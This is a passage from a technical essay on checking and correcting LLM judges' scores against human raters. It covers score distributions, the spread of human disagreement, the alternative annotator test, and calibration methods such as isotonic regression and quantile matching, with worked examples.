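| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Of the six models, Mistral had the score distribution closest to the experts' but by far the lowest correlation with them. It gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries, compared with 89% for the experts. If Mistral's scores were shuffled randomly among the summaries, they would still match an expert's about 86% of the time. Mistral was also the only model to pass the study's test for replacing a human annotator on this criterion.

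Choosing a rating scale by its histogram can go wrong in the same way, because the share of high scores could easily be about right while many of the individual scores are wrong. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, models rated 47% to 52% of texts as highly toxic on continuous scales that included negative numbers, but only 12% to 22% on those that didn't. The share in the human labels was 43%, so the scales with negative numbers came closer. However, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges, working on different texts, overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3.

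Some studies, such as *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), adjust the judge's scores until their histogram matches the human one. A good match after this adjustment is not evidence about the judge, because the adjustment was designed to produce it.

### Different histograms, unknown cause

A large distance proves that the judge and the panel disagree. If both graded the same texts, exact agreement is at most 1 minus the total variation distance, and the mean absolute error is at least the Wasserstein distance. For Gemini 1.5 Pro's fluency scores, that means at most 12% exact agreement and an average error of at least 1.85 points. When the distances are small, these limits are too loose to be useful.

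Gemini's average fluency score was 1.85 points below the experts', which equals the Wasserstein distance, so the whole histogram moved downwards. General severity would produce this shift, but so would marking down text without capital letters, because all the SummEval summaries are in lower case. Severity probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Gemini's correlation with the experts on fluency was only 0.19, while GPT-4o's was 0.43 on the same summaries. These correlations compare scores summary by summary and can't be calculated from the histograms.

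The difference is clearer in scores for clock drawings. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock as a quick test for cognitive impairment, and score the result from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score. The models gave fewer 0s and 5s than the human raters did, and more 1s and 4s.

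GPT-5 gave both the lowest and highest scores less often than people did, but apparently for different reasons. The table shows how often it gave each extreme score to drawings that people had scored at that extreme or one level away.

| | Drawings to which GPT-5 gave that score |
|---|---|
| **Score of 0** | |
| People gave 0 | 35% |
| People gave 1 | 2% |
| **Score of 5** | |
| People gave 5 | 22% |
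| People gave 4 | 26% |

At the low end, GPT-5 clearly distinguished the two groups but gave 0s only to worse drawings than people did, which looks like a difference in cutoffs. At the high end, it was about as likely to give a 5 to drawings that people scored 4 as to those they scored 5. A stricter cutoff can't explain that, because with one, the few 5s should have gone mostly to the best drawings.

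Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bunching is a scoring habit and not a failure to see differences, because GPT-5 was able to give a 5. The figures are evidence for this conclusion for the 0s but against it for the 5s. GPT-5 may have missed what separates a 4 from a 5 or looked for something else. Noise in the human scores is a less likely explanation, since an image model trained on such scores reproduced them well and had no consistent tendency towards the middle.

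GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22% of the drawings that humans had scored 5, and to 52% when it was shown thirty scored example drawings, five for each level. For drawings that humans had scored 0, the share of matching scores rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical terms from the prompt, in case they had made the model cautious, cut the share for 5s to 5%.

The usual summary statistics showed little of this. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best trained image model. Scores away from the ends of the scale tend to do well on that measure, because a 1 or a 4 is within one point of three levels, while a 0 or a 5 is within one point of only two.

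## The spread of human opinion on a single item

Suppose five people give a summary 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and an LLM judge gives it a 3 on every run. The judge matches the panel's median and most common score, and is only 0.4 points from the average. But two of the five people thought the summary was good and one thought it was poor, and the judge's output doesn't show that disagreement.

A pooled histogram may not show this mismatch at all. If people split evenly between 2 and 4 on each of two poems, a judge that always gives the first poem a 2 and the second a 4 will have the same pooled distribution. To find the mismatch, a researcher needs several human ratings of each item and the judge's distribution of scores for that item.

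### Getting a distribution from one judge

The most direct source is the judge's own probabilities. Before a language model writes a score, it computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each score it could write. These convert into probabilities:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

One call to the model is enough, but not every provider supplies the token probabilities. *SAJA*, a paper on calibrating judges, treats them as unavailable from commercial services. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got them from OpenAI, but only for the five most likely tokens, which is just enough for a five-point scale.

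The probabilities a model assigns to ratings describe its own uncertainty about what to write next. Models mostly learn from examples with a single correct answer, and Chen and colleagues note that the resulting probabilities tend to concentrate on a few options. A probability of 0.4 for a rating of 3 therefore doesn't show that 40% of people would give a 3, unless someone has checked the model's probabilities against human ratings.

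Repeated sampling works with any judge. If the judge writes only a score, though, sampling estimates the probability of each score less precisely than reading the token probabilities directly. With 20 runs, an estimated probability of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.11.

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) drew 20 labels per item from Claude 3 Sonnet. One dataset was MNLI, where people decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where at most three of five people chose the same label, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.93 among the model's 20 labels. Part of that consistency comes from a sampling setting that dropped unlikely options, so a label with a probability of 0.8 or more would appear on every run.

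A higher temperature would make the runs differ more on every item, whether or not people disagree about it. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

Some evidence suggests that models express uncertainty more often where people disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had three annotators and several models answer questions about court opinions, with "hard to say" as one of the options. The models chose it more often when the annotators agreed less. But a model that answers "hard to say" hasn't reproduced a split between people who are sure of opposite answers. If there were only three options, then whenever all three annotators gave different answers, one of them must also have chosen "hard to say".

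### Several judges in place of several people

Different models can disagree for lasting reasons, such as different training data. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disagreements resemble human ones. Trained students and three open-weight models sorted passages from speeches into ten categories, including four kinds of solidarity with migrants and four kinds of anti-solidarity. For each passage, the researchers compared the models' votes with the students' using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

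The average divergence was 0.39 between the three models and the students, and 0.35 between two groups of students. For single models, each of which put all its weight on one category, it was 0.48 to 0.50. When the researchers shuffled the models' predictions among the passages, the divergence rose to 0.69.

Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. Their comparison of three models with single models only weakly supports this, because only a group of three can split its vote. If people divide 60 to 40, a single vote for the majority has a total variation distance of 0.40 from them, while a two-to-one vote for the majority has a distance of 0.07. Three models that split at random on contested passages would also be closer to the human distribution than a single model. The shuffled baseline can't rule out random splitting as the explanation,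 because shuffling also destroys the models' correct answers.

The human baseline is probably too easy as well. At most five students labelled each passage, so at least one of the two groups had no more than two people, and groups that small differ a lot by chance. Comparing three new students with the whole panel would probably have given a figure below 0.35, which would leave the models further behind.

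The models also made many of the same mistakes. In two thirds of the cases where their majority vote was wrong, all three were wrong. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong category 45 to 49% of the time.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used language-inference questions with large numbers of human labels. If $h_i$ is the list of human label shares on item $i$, the labels of $m$ randomly chosen people have an expected squared distance from those shares of

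$$\frac{J}{m},\qquad J=\frac1n\sum_i\left(1-\lVert h_i\rVert^2\right)$$

Dividing $J$ by the judge panel's squared distance gives the number of people it would take to do equally well. On three tasks, a panel of 32 judges did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. By extrapolation, adding more similar judges would raise these numbers to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

Even these low figures overstate how well the judges reproduce the variety in human opinion. Suppose people's label shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One person's label has an expected squared distance of 0.54 from these shares, while a judge that always gives the most common label has a squared distance of 0.26. That judge is worth 2.1 people by this measure, although it shows no disagreement. With shares of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it would be worth 5.2. A panel could therefore reach the reported figures mostly by finding the most common label.

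### What the mean adds, and what reasoning removes

A judge's probabilities can be useful even if they don't match the spread of human opinion. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of the judge's distribution with its most likely score. The mean did better in all the settings they evaluated.

One likely reason is that the mean breaks ties. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, and another a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.3 and 3.7. This is a good reason to use the mean where the probabilities are available, but it shows only that they carry information about quality, not that they match the spread of human opinion.

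Asking the judge to reason in writing before it scores can remove much of this information. Wang and colleagues found that it can collapse the spread of the judge's distribution. Once a model has written that a summary is accurate but badly organised and deserves a 3, it will almost certainly write a 3. The remaining uncertainty lies in which argument it happened to write:

$$P(k)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(k\mid r)$$

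where $r$ is a piece of reasoning. If half of the possible arguments end in a 2 and half in a 4, the judge looks certain after any one of them. Recovering the spread requires sampling the reasoning many times, at a much higher cost.

Newer work by Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) is more favourable to longer reasoning, finding that it brought models' distributions closer to human ones. However, the content of the reasoning mainly determined which option ranked first, while the model's existing tendencies accounted for over 80% of how it ranked the options. These results are compatible because a distribution can move closer to the human one when its top option is right more often, even if it represents the minority no better.

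### Training a judge on the human distribution

If a judge's own probabilities don't match people's, developers can train it until they do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of on the most common label alone. With $p$ for the human shares, $q$ for the judge's probabilities and $r$ for a target that puts everything on the most common label, the quantity to minimise is

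$$\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(q,r)$$

The Kullback–Leibler term rewards matching the share of annotators who chose each label. The cross-entropy term, added to stabilise training, rewards choosing the most common label. A handful of annotators gives only a noisy estimate of these shares, so training also shifted the target slightly at each step, in whichever direction the model fitted worst. The trained judges matched human distributions better than both untrained models and models trained only on the most common label.

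When $\alpha$ is below 1, the stabilising term trains the judge to show less disagreement than the human raters did. Leaving aside the shifts in the target, the probabilities that minimise the whole expression are $q=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r$. For human shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.8, that gives 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08.

In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) changed the judge's internal activity without changing its weights. For texts with known ratings, they found the smallest change at one layer needed to make the judge's output match the distribution of human ratings. Most of these changes lay along a few shared directions. The researchers then trained a small predictor to estimate how far to move along each direction for a new text, using only the judge's internal activity and original logits.

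They compared this method with several others on 14 benchmarks, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. One of the others was NAPHA, which Steindl and colleagues introduced in *Post-hoc alignment of LLM-judges to human judgment distribution* (2026). It adjusts the judge's output probabilities towards the human shares, taking into account how uncertain the output is. The distances in the table are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence with natural logarithms, so they run from 0 to 0.83 and aren't comparable with the German figures.

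| Method | What it changes | Mean distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted judge | nothing | 0.565 |
| NAPHA | output probabilities | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, log-probability version | output probabilities | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration | output probabilities | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | activity at one layer | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning, after Chen and colleagues | the model's weights | 0.338 |

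On 13 of the 14 benchmarks, steering had the lowest distance of the methods that don't change the model's weights, and it trained about 88 times fewer parameters than fine-tuning. But Dirichlet calibration, a much simpler adjustment of the output, achieved 88% of steering's reduction in distance.

Much of the reduction may have little to do with individual texts. On SummEval's consistency criterion, where about nine in ten expert ratings are 5s, the distance fell from 0.772 to 0.209 with Dirichlet calibration and 0.159 with steering. A judge that ignored the summary and always predicted the usual mix of ratings would probably do well too. The main comparison doesn't include such a judge, so it can't show how much of the reduction comes from learning how people use the scale and how much from learning which texts divide them.

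Steering also raised the average rank correlation with people's mean scores from 0.449 to 0.579. No fixed mix of ratings could do that, so the method captures something about individual texts. But this result is again about average quality. A direct test would correlate the predicted spread with the human spread across texts.

No method could reach a distance of 0 on these data, because the human shares are estimates. Suppose people are equally likely to give a text a 4 or a 5, and three of them rate it. A judge with exactly the right probabilities would still be, on average, 0.21 from the observed shares.

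Steering also requires access to the model's internals and human ratings for each criterion. It transferred poorly between benchmarks in early tests, and it made some good predictions worse.

### Where people agree and where they don't

A researcher who has only a judge's final labels can still use human disagreement by grouping items by how much the human raters agreed and checking the judge in each group. Elangovan and colleagues did this for MNLI. The table compares alpha among the five human raters with alpha between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet's label.

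| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | People with each other | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| At most three agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all pairs, the judge seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. It does worse than they do where the answer is clearest to them, and seems to do better where they are divided. Elangovan and colleagues argue that contested items can make a judge look better than it is, and show that even random labels can look better this way. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin toss always agrees with one of them, even though they disagree with each other.

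However, the grouping exaggerates the contrast at both ends. People agree perfectly in the top group because the researchers selected pairs on which all five agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. For the bottom group, the researchers selected pairs on which people disagreed, then calculated human agreement from those same people's judgments.

This selection effect can be strong. Suppose each rater independently gives a text a 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and we keep only the texts that one rater gave a 2 and another gave a 4. The squared difference between those two scores is always 4, but a third rater with the same probabilities has an average squared difference of only 1.5 from each of them. An LLM judge that scored the same way as this third rater would therefore seem to agree with the first two much better than they agree with each other.

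He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and code readability. On every criterion, more than a third of the items had less than high agreement. To compare the judge with people more fairly, they left out one person at a time and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others, rather than using the average agreement between people. The judge and the left-out person are then both compared with a median, which is less noisy than a single rating.

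The study handled the selection effect in two ways. Six people had rated each commit message, so it used three of the ratings to identify contested messages and the other three as the human baseline. It also held out one rater and treated that person as the judge. If the held-out rater also seems to beat the panel on contested items, an LLM judge's advantage on those items is not evidence that it rates better than a person.

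Overall, the best judge from each original study fell below the human baseline. On contested commit messages, GPT-4's apparent advantage in assessing how well a message explains a change shrank against the fairer baseline. On contested code summaries, left-out human raters showed the same apparent advantage in assessing content as GPT-4-turbo. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

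### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* also leaves out one person at a time to determine whether a judge can replace a human annotator. For each item, the test measures how close the left-out person and the judge each are to the rest of the panel. For categories, closeness is the share of those remaining people who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the root mean squared error, where lower means closer.

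Let $\rho^{\text{judge}}_j$ be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as person $j$, and $\rho^{\text{person}}_j$ the share on which person $j$ is at least as close as the judge. The judge beats person $j$ if a t-test shows that

$$\rho^{\text{judge}}_j>\rho^{\text{person}}_j-\varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

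An $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 is generous to the judge. Ties cancel out, so a judge that is closer than an expert on 12% of items and further away on 30% would still count as beating that expert, given enough items.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on the four datasets with numerical ratings.

| Ratings | People's correlation with each other | GPT-4o's correlation with people | Share of people beaten |
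|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.67 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Quality of prompts | 0.41 | 0.47 | 69% |
| Skin lesions | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0% |
| SummEval summaries | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0% |

GPT-4o failed the test on SummEval but passed it on prompts, even though its correlation was lower on prompts. People agreed much less about prompts, which made each rater easier to replace. At least one of the six models passed on nine of the ten datasets, though on SummEval this happened only with scored examples in the prompt. A judge that passes on one task may fail on another, so the test has to be repeated for each task.

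A judge can pass without reproducing human disagreement. For the summary rated 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, a judge that always gives a 3 does very well.

| Person left out | Person's error | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| Gave 2 | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| Gave 3 (two people) | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Gave 4 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Gave 5 | 2.12 | 0.71 |

The judge beats three people and ties with two. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the majority label for categories and the average for ratings. A judge that drew its rating at random from the same distribution as the people would win and lose equally often, and would pass only because of $\varepsilon$. The test therefore suits a developer who wants one good label per item, but is of little use to one who wants the range of opinion.

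### Whether carelessness is worth copying

Some human disagreement is error. Suppose every attentive reader gives a fluent summary a 5 on a five-point scale, but 15% of raters click at random. About 88% of the ratings will be 5s, and each other score will get about 3%. A judge that learned this distribution would put a 3% probability on the lowest score for a summary that no attentive reader dislikes.

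This is a good reason not to treat every histogram of human ratings as a target, but it doesn't justify ignoring the spread. Elangovan and colleagues distinguish random mistakes from task ambiguity and from differences in perception, which are expected when people rate something like readability. Discarding the ratings furthest from the majority would remove both mistakes and minority opinions. In the Thai bar examination, it would have removed the rating of the examiner who treated the missing citation as decisive.

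Asking the same people to rate the same texts again can help separate lasting differences of opinion from raters' inconsistency. Suppose ratings of a poem have a variance of 1.0, and each person's two ratings have an average squared difference of 0.8. Half of that difference, 0.4, is the variance from inconsistency, which leaves 0.6 for lasting differences between people. The full 1.0 is the right target for predicting the next rating, and 0.6 is the right target for representing readers' opinions. The method is imperfect because a rater who always clicks 3 looks perfectly consistent, and other raters may remember their first answer.

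More ratings per item are also necessary. If 70% of people would choose one label and 30% another, a panel of five will be unanimous about 17% of the time, and the item will look uncontested. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier research that collected 100 labels each for selected language-inference examples. The new majority label differed from the original for 25% of the examples in one dataset and 32% in another.

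Whether a judge should reproduce the spread depends on what its scores are for. A website that wants to know how many readers would find a comment offensive needs the distribution, because a comment that offends a third of readers can get the same majority label as one that offends nobody. For a student's essay, the judge's average is a better grade than one drawn at random from the range examiners might give, which would reproduce their disagreement but be unfair. A wide spread is a reason to have a person look at the essay.

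## Telling the mismatches apart by correcting the scores

If a judge differs from people only in how it uses the scale, a table that converts its scores to theirs will correct the mismatch and should also work on new texts. To test for this, researchers learn a monotone remapping on one set of human-scored items (the anchors) and apply it to another set. The remapping gives each judge score a new value without reversing the order of any two scores. If the error disappears, the mismatch was one of scale. Any remaining error comes from noise, from quality levels that the judge has merged, or from criterion misalignment.

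### Correcting the eight answers

In the eight-answer example, Judge A gives 2 points plus half the panel's score, Judge B adds a point for long answers and takes one off for short ones, and Judge C gives only 2s and 4s. Isotonic regression finds the monotone remapping with the smallest squared error. It replaces each judge score with the average panel score of the answers the judge gave that score. If a higher judge score would get a lower replacement than the score below it, the method pools the answers from both scores and replaces both with the pooled average.

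Judge A's five scores become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the same as the panel's. Judge B gave a 1 to an answer that the panel scored 2, and a 2 to two answers that the panel scored 1 and 2. The replacements would be 2 and 1.5, but these are in the wrong order, so the method pools the three answers and replaces both scores with the panel's average, 1.67. Judge B's 3s and 4s all become 3.5. Judge C's scores don't change, because the panel's average is 2 for its 2s and 4 for its 4s.

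| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error before | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error after | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Rise in the gap with length, before | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rise in the gap with length, after | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last two rows give the average rise in the gap (the judge's score minus the panel's) with each step from short to medium to long answers. Before correction, Judge A's gap rises with length only because the long answers happen to be weaker. The remapping removes this misleading rise, so it has to come before any regression of the gap on features.

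After correction, Judge B still scores long answers 0.58 points too high and short ones 0.42 too low. The remaining slope is only half of the judge's real preference for longer answers, because the pooling averaged out the rest.

Judge B's error fell a little even though the judge uses the scale exactly as the panel does. Isotonic regression moves scores towards the average when they predict the panel's scores poorly, and this lowers the error of any imperfect judge. If a judge gave random scores with the panel's average and spread, the best remapping would give every answer the average score and cut the root mean squared error by 29%. A partial fall in error is therefore weak evidence of a scale mismatch.

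These figures also overstate how well the method works, because they come from the same eight answers it was fitted to. If we leave out each answer in turn, fit the remapping on the other seven and predict the one left out, the average error is 0.25 for Judge A, 0.85 for Judge B and 0.67 for Judge C. For Judges B and C, that is worse than no correction. A straight line fitted to any seven of Judge A's answers predicts the eighth perfectly, so a simpler correction is much safer when there are few anchors.

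### Four kinds of correction

The simplest correction, a mean offset, adds the same number to every judge score so that the judge's average matches the panel's. A linear correction also changes the spread. Isotonic regression can bend anywhere as long as it never slopes downwards. Equipercentile equating, which testing organisations use to put two versions of an exam on one scale, gives a judge score the human score with the same percentile rank. With $x$ for the judge's score, $y$ for the human score and $F$ for the share of scores at or below a value,

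$$g_{\text{offset}}(x)=x+\bar y-\bar x,\qquad g_{\text{linear}}(x)=\bar y+b\,(x-\bar x),\qquad g_{\text{equi}}(x)=F_y^{-1}\big(F_x(x)\big)$$

The slope $b$ has two common versions. Regression uses $b=r\,s_y/s_x$, which gives the best prediction of the human score. Linear equating uses $b=s_y/s_x$, which gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human ones. Their root mean squared errors are

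$$\text{regression: } s_y\sqrt{1-r^2},\qquad \text{equating: } s_y\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, regression has an error of 0.87 human standard deviations. Equating has an error of 1.00, the same as giving every text the average human score.

Equating predicts individual scores less accurately, but it is a better test of scale because it can't reduce the error by shrinking scores towards the average. It corrects Judge A's scores and leaves Judge B's unchanged. However, noise in the human ratings widens their distribution, so equating would stretch even a perfect judge's scores too far.

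*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which converts the combined verdicts of several judges into probabilities, found that isotonic regression overfitted the calibration data when the judges' scores took only a few distinct values. The paper recommends Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, when calibration data are scarce.

Correcting the scores can also narrow their range. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted isotonic regressions to 330 expert scores because its LLM judges were too strict. This necessarily removed the average offset, but it also moved the scores closer together. The study attributes this to the ceiling at 5, which left high scores little room to rise. Shrinkage towards the average probably contributed too.

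### What 100 anchor essays can repair

Sunkavalli tried three of these corrections on the Portuguese essays from his audit, which have human scores out of 1,000. He fitted the corrections for each judge on 100 anchor essays, measured the error on 400 others, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The table gives the root mean squared error averaged over the judges. The last two columns are for Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, with a pass mark of 600. A false fail is an essay that passes by the human score but fails by the judge's.

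| Correction | Error (points) | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Correcting for the mean offset gave most of the improvement and needed few anchors. The error was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Estimating the offset from $n$ anchors multiplies the final error by about $\sqrt{1+1/n}$, so using 10 anchors adds only about 5%.

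Sunkavalli attributes the equipercentile correction's larger error to overfitting, but the formulas above suggest a simpler reason. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them average 0.515. With these values, the expected error is 154 for regression and 177 for equating, almost exactly the reported 154 and 178. More anchors would therefore hardly have reduced the equipercentile correction's error. The study calls its linear method "linear equating", but the method's error matches that of a regression line.

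Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points, so the linear correction is only 14% better than ignoring the essays. Noise in the human scores explains part of the remaining error. If their reliability were 0.7, even a perfect judge would have an error of about 99 points. A linear correction could not then remove the difference between 99 and 154, and most of it would probably remain after any remapping.

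The offset cut the share of wrong pass/fail decisions from 57% to 26%. The uncorrected judge did worse than passing every essay, which would have been wrong for at most 44% of them, because at least 56% pass by the human score. Equipercentile correction got slightly more decisions wrong (28%), but its false fails and false passes balanced, so its overall pass rate matched the human one, while the offset's was 6 points too high.

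Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions on their own, even after correction. He also checked uncorrected judges on one set of English essays, using the second trained rater's score as the standard. The judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays (median 66%), while the first trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

### Two newer remapping methods

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 corrections on five datasets with five-point scales. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models. Their own method, streaming quantile matching, is equipercentile equating that updates after every new anchor. It needs only running counts of how often the judge and the human raters have given each score.

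| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (implied by the reported gains) | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

These figures are medians over combinations of dataset, criterion and judge. Isotonic regression cut the error by 26% but made the distribution of scores less like the human one, as shrinkage would. Quantile matching improved both. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 before and after correction, so correcting the scores did not improve how they ranked the texts.

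Quantile matching also had a smaller error than regression, which is surprising because the audit found the opposite. The audit squared its errors, which gives large misses more weight. The study's comparison may also favour the streaming methods, because its plots of these results use each method's best checkpoint on the held-out items. A method that updates after every anchor has many checkpoints to choose from, while isotonic regression is fitted once and has only one.

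Quantile matching can also go wrong when a judge uses few levels. Half of Judge C's scores are 2s, and the panel's cumulative share first reaches one half at a score of 3. The formula, applied literally, therefore turns Judge C's 2s into 3s and its 4s into 5s, which doubles its error from 0.50 to 1.00. Using the middle of each score's percentile range instead of the top leaves Judge C's scores unchanged.

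No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric. Subasic and colleagues attribute this to the variety of rubrics and recommend a separate correction for each task or criterion. Separate corrections would help if the judge scores too low on some rubrics and too high on others, but not if it misreads the rubrics.

Morandi instead fits a Bayesian linear model:

$$y_i\sim\mathcal N(\alpha+\beta x_i,\ \sigma^2)$$

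The intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ define the correction, and $\sigma$ measures what the correction can't explain. A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values for each corrected score. When a judge uses several rubrics, the model assumes that their parameters come from a common distribution, so data from the other rubrics can help estimate the parameters of a new rubric with only five anchors.

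Morandi compared this model with a neural network that learns a curved remapping. He used a simulated judge, whose scores he generated from GPT-4's ratings with a formula that contained an offset, compression, a curve, a bonus for wordy answers and random noise. The error before correction was 0.74 points.

| Mean absolute error | 100 anchors | 1,500 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear model | 0.356 | 0.359 |
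| Curved remapping | 0.340 | 0.320 |

Because the causes of the error are known, this experiment is a good test of whether correcting the scores can diagnose a mismatch. The straight-line correction removed about half the error. Adding anchors didn't help, because a straight line can't follow a curve. The curved remapping removed a little more. Most of the remaining 0.32 points of error must come from the noise and the bonus for wordiness, which no remapping can undo. However, the curved method was run only once, and the experiment included no human ratings.

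Morandi also proposes an alarm for when $\beta$ is probably below 0.3, arguing that the judge's scores are then effectively unrelated to people's and no correction will help. The correlation itself is a better warning, because the slope $\beta$ also depends on the two spreads. A judge with a correlation of 0.7 and four times the human spread has a $\beta$ of 0.18 and would set off the alarm, while one with a correlation of 0.2 and a third of the human spread has a $\beta$ of 0.6 and would not.

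### Corrections that use several scores

Remapping a single score can't change how much weight the judge gives to each quality. If the judge scores several criteria separately, a regression can learn new weights from human scores. *SAJA* does this with one call to the judge per text. On SummEval, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60 after correcting a single score and 0.74 when using several rubric scores. This suggests that part of the disagreement came from the weights, and that the judge's separate scores contained some of the information the single score lacked.

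*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the *RULERS* paper, combines new weights with equating. A model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, and the judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes evidence from the text. A ridge regression, which keeps its coefficients small to avoid overfitting, then combines the resulting trait scores, their squares and their products into one score. A quantile mapping then adjusts these combined scores so that their distribution matches that of the human scores. The regression and the mapping are fitted on 200 human-scored texts.

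To find out how much the correction contributes, the researchers applied the same two steps to the scores of a plain judge that gives one overall mark. The table shows quadratically weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| | Plain judge | Plain judge, corrected | Full *RULERS* method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (school essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| DREsS (learners' essays) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
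| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG (text from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

On the school essays, correcting the plain judge's single mark closed a third of the gap, so at least two thirds of the improvement came from something other than rescaling. Hong and colleagues credit the fixed checklist and the quoted evidence. But their regression could also reweight several traits to fit the human scores, while the plain judge gave only one score. A fairer comparison would run the same regression on separate trait scores from a plain judge.

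Without the final quantile mapping, kappa on the school essays fell from 0.708 to 0.657. The narrower spread of regression predictions would explain most of this drop. If the correlation is 0.708 and the scores have that narrower spread, the formula for weighted kappa gives about 0.67. The quantile mapping apparently restored the spread without making the method better at telling good essays from bad ones.

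### Why a matched histogram proves little

Corrections that match distributions invite an argument like this:

1. Before correction, the judge's histogram differed from the panel's.
2. After correction, the two histograms match, even on new texts.
3. A judge that rewarded different qualities would have a different histogram.
4. So the corrected judge scores as the panel does.

The third step is false. Suppose a judge ignores the texts and gives each one a random number from 0 to 100. Equipercentile equating would turn the lowest numbers into 1s, the next lowest into 2s and so on, in the panel's proportions. The histograms would match on new texts too, because neither the distribution of the judge's random numbers nor that of the panel's scores would change. But the corrected scores would still be unrelated to quality. A match is informative only if the judge's ordering of the texts is already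 known to be right, as with Judge A.

Relying on the histogram is risky because quantile matching keeps the judge's order even when that order is wrong. Morandi also warns against relying on it, but his reason is slightly wrong. He writes that quantile matching may turn a high judge score into a low corrected one because it ignores which scores belong to the same item, but the mapping never reverses the judge's order.

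### An order for the tests

The tests depend on one another, so their order matters.

1. Have several people score the same items and run the judge on each item more than once. This gives the reliability of both sides, and so the error that noise alone would leave.
2. Set some items aside. Fit every correction on the rest and measure the error only on the items set aside.
3. Compare an offset, a line and a curved monotone remapping. If the offset does as well as the others, the scale mismatch is mainly severity. A further gain from equating the spreads points to compression, and a gain from the curve points to uneven cutoffs.
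4. Compare the remaining error with the error expected from noise. If they are about equal, stop.
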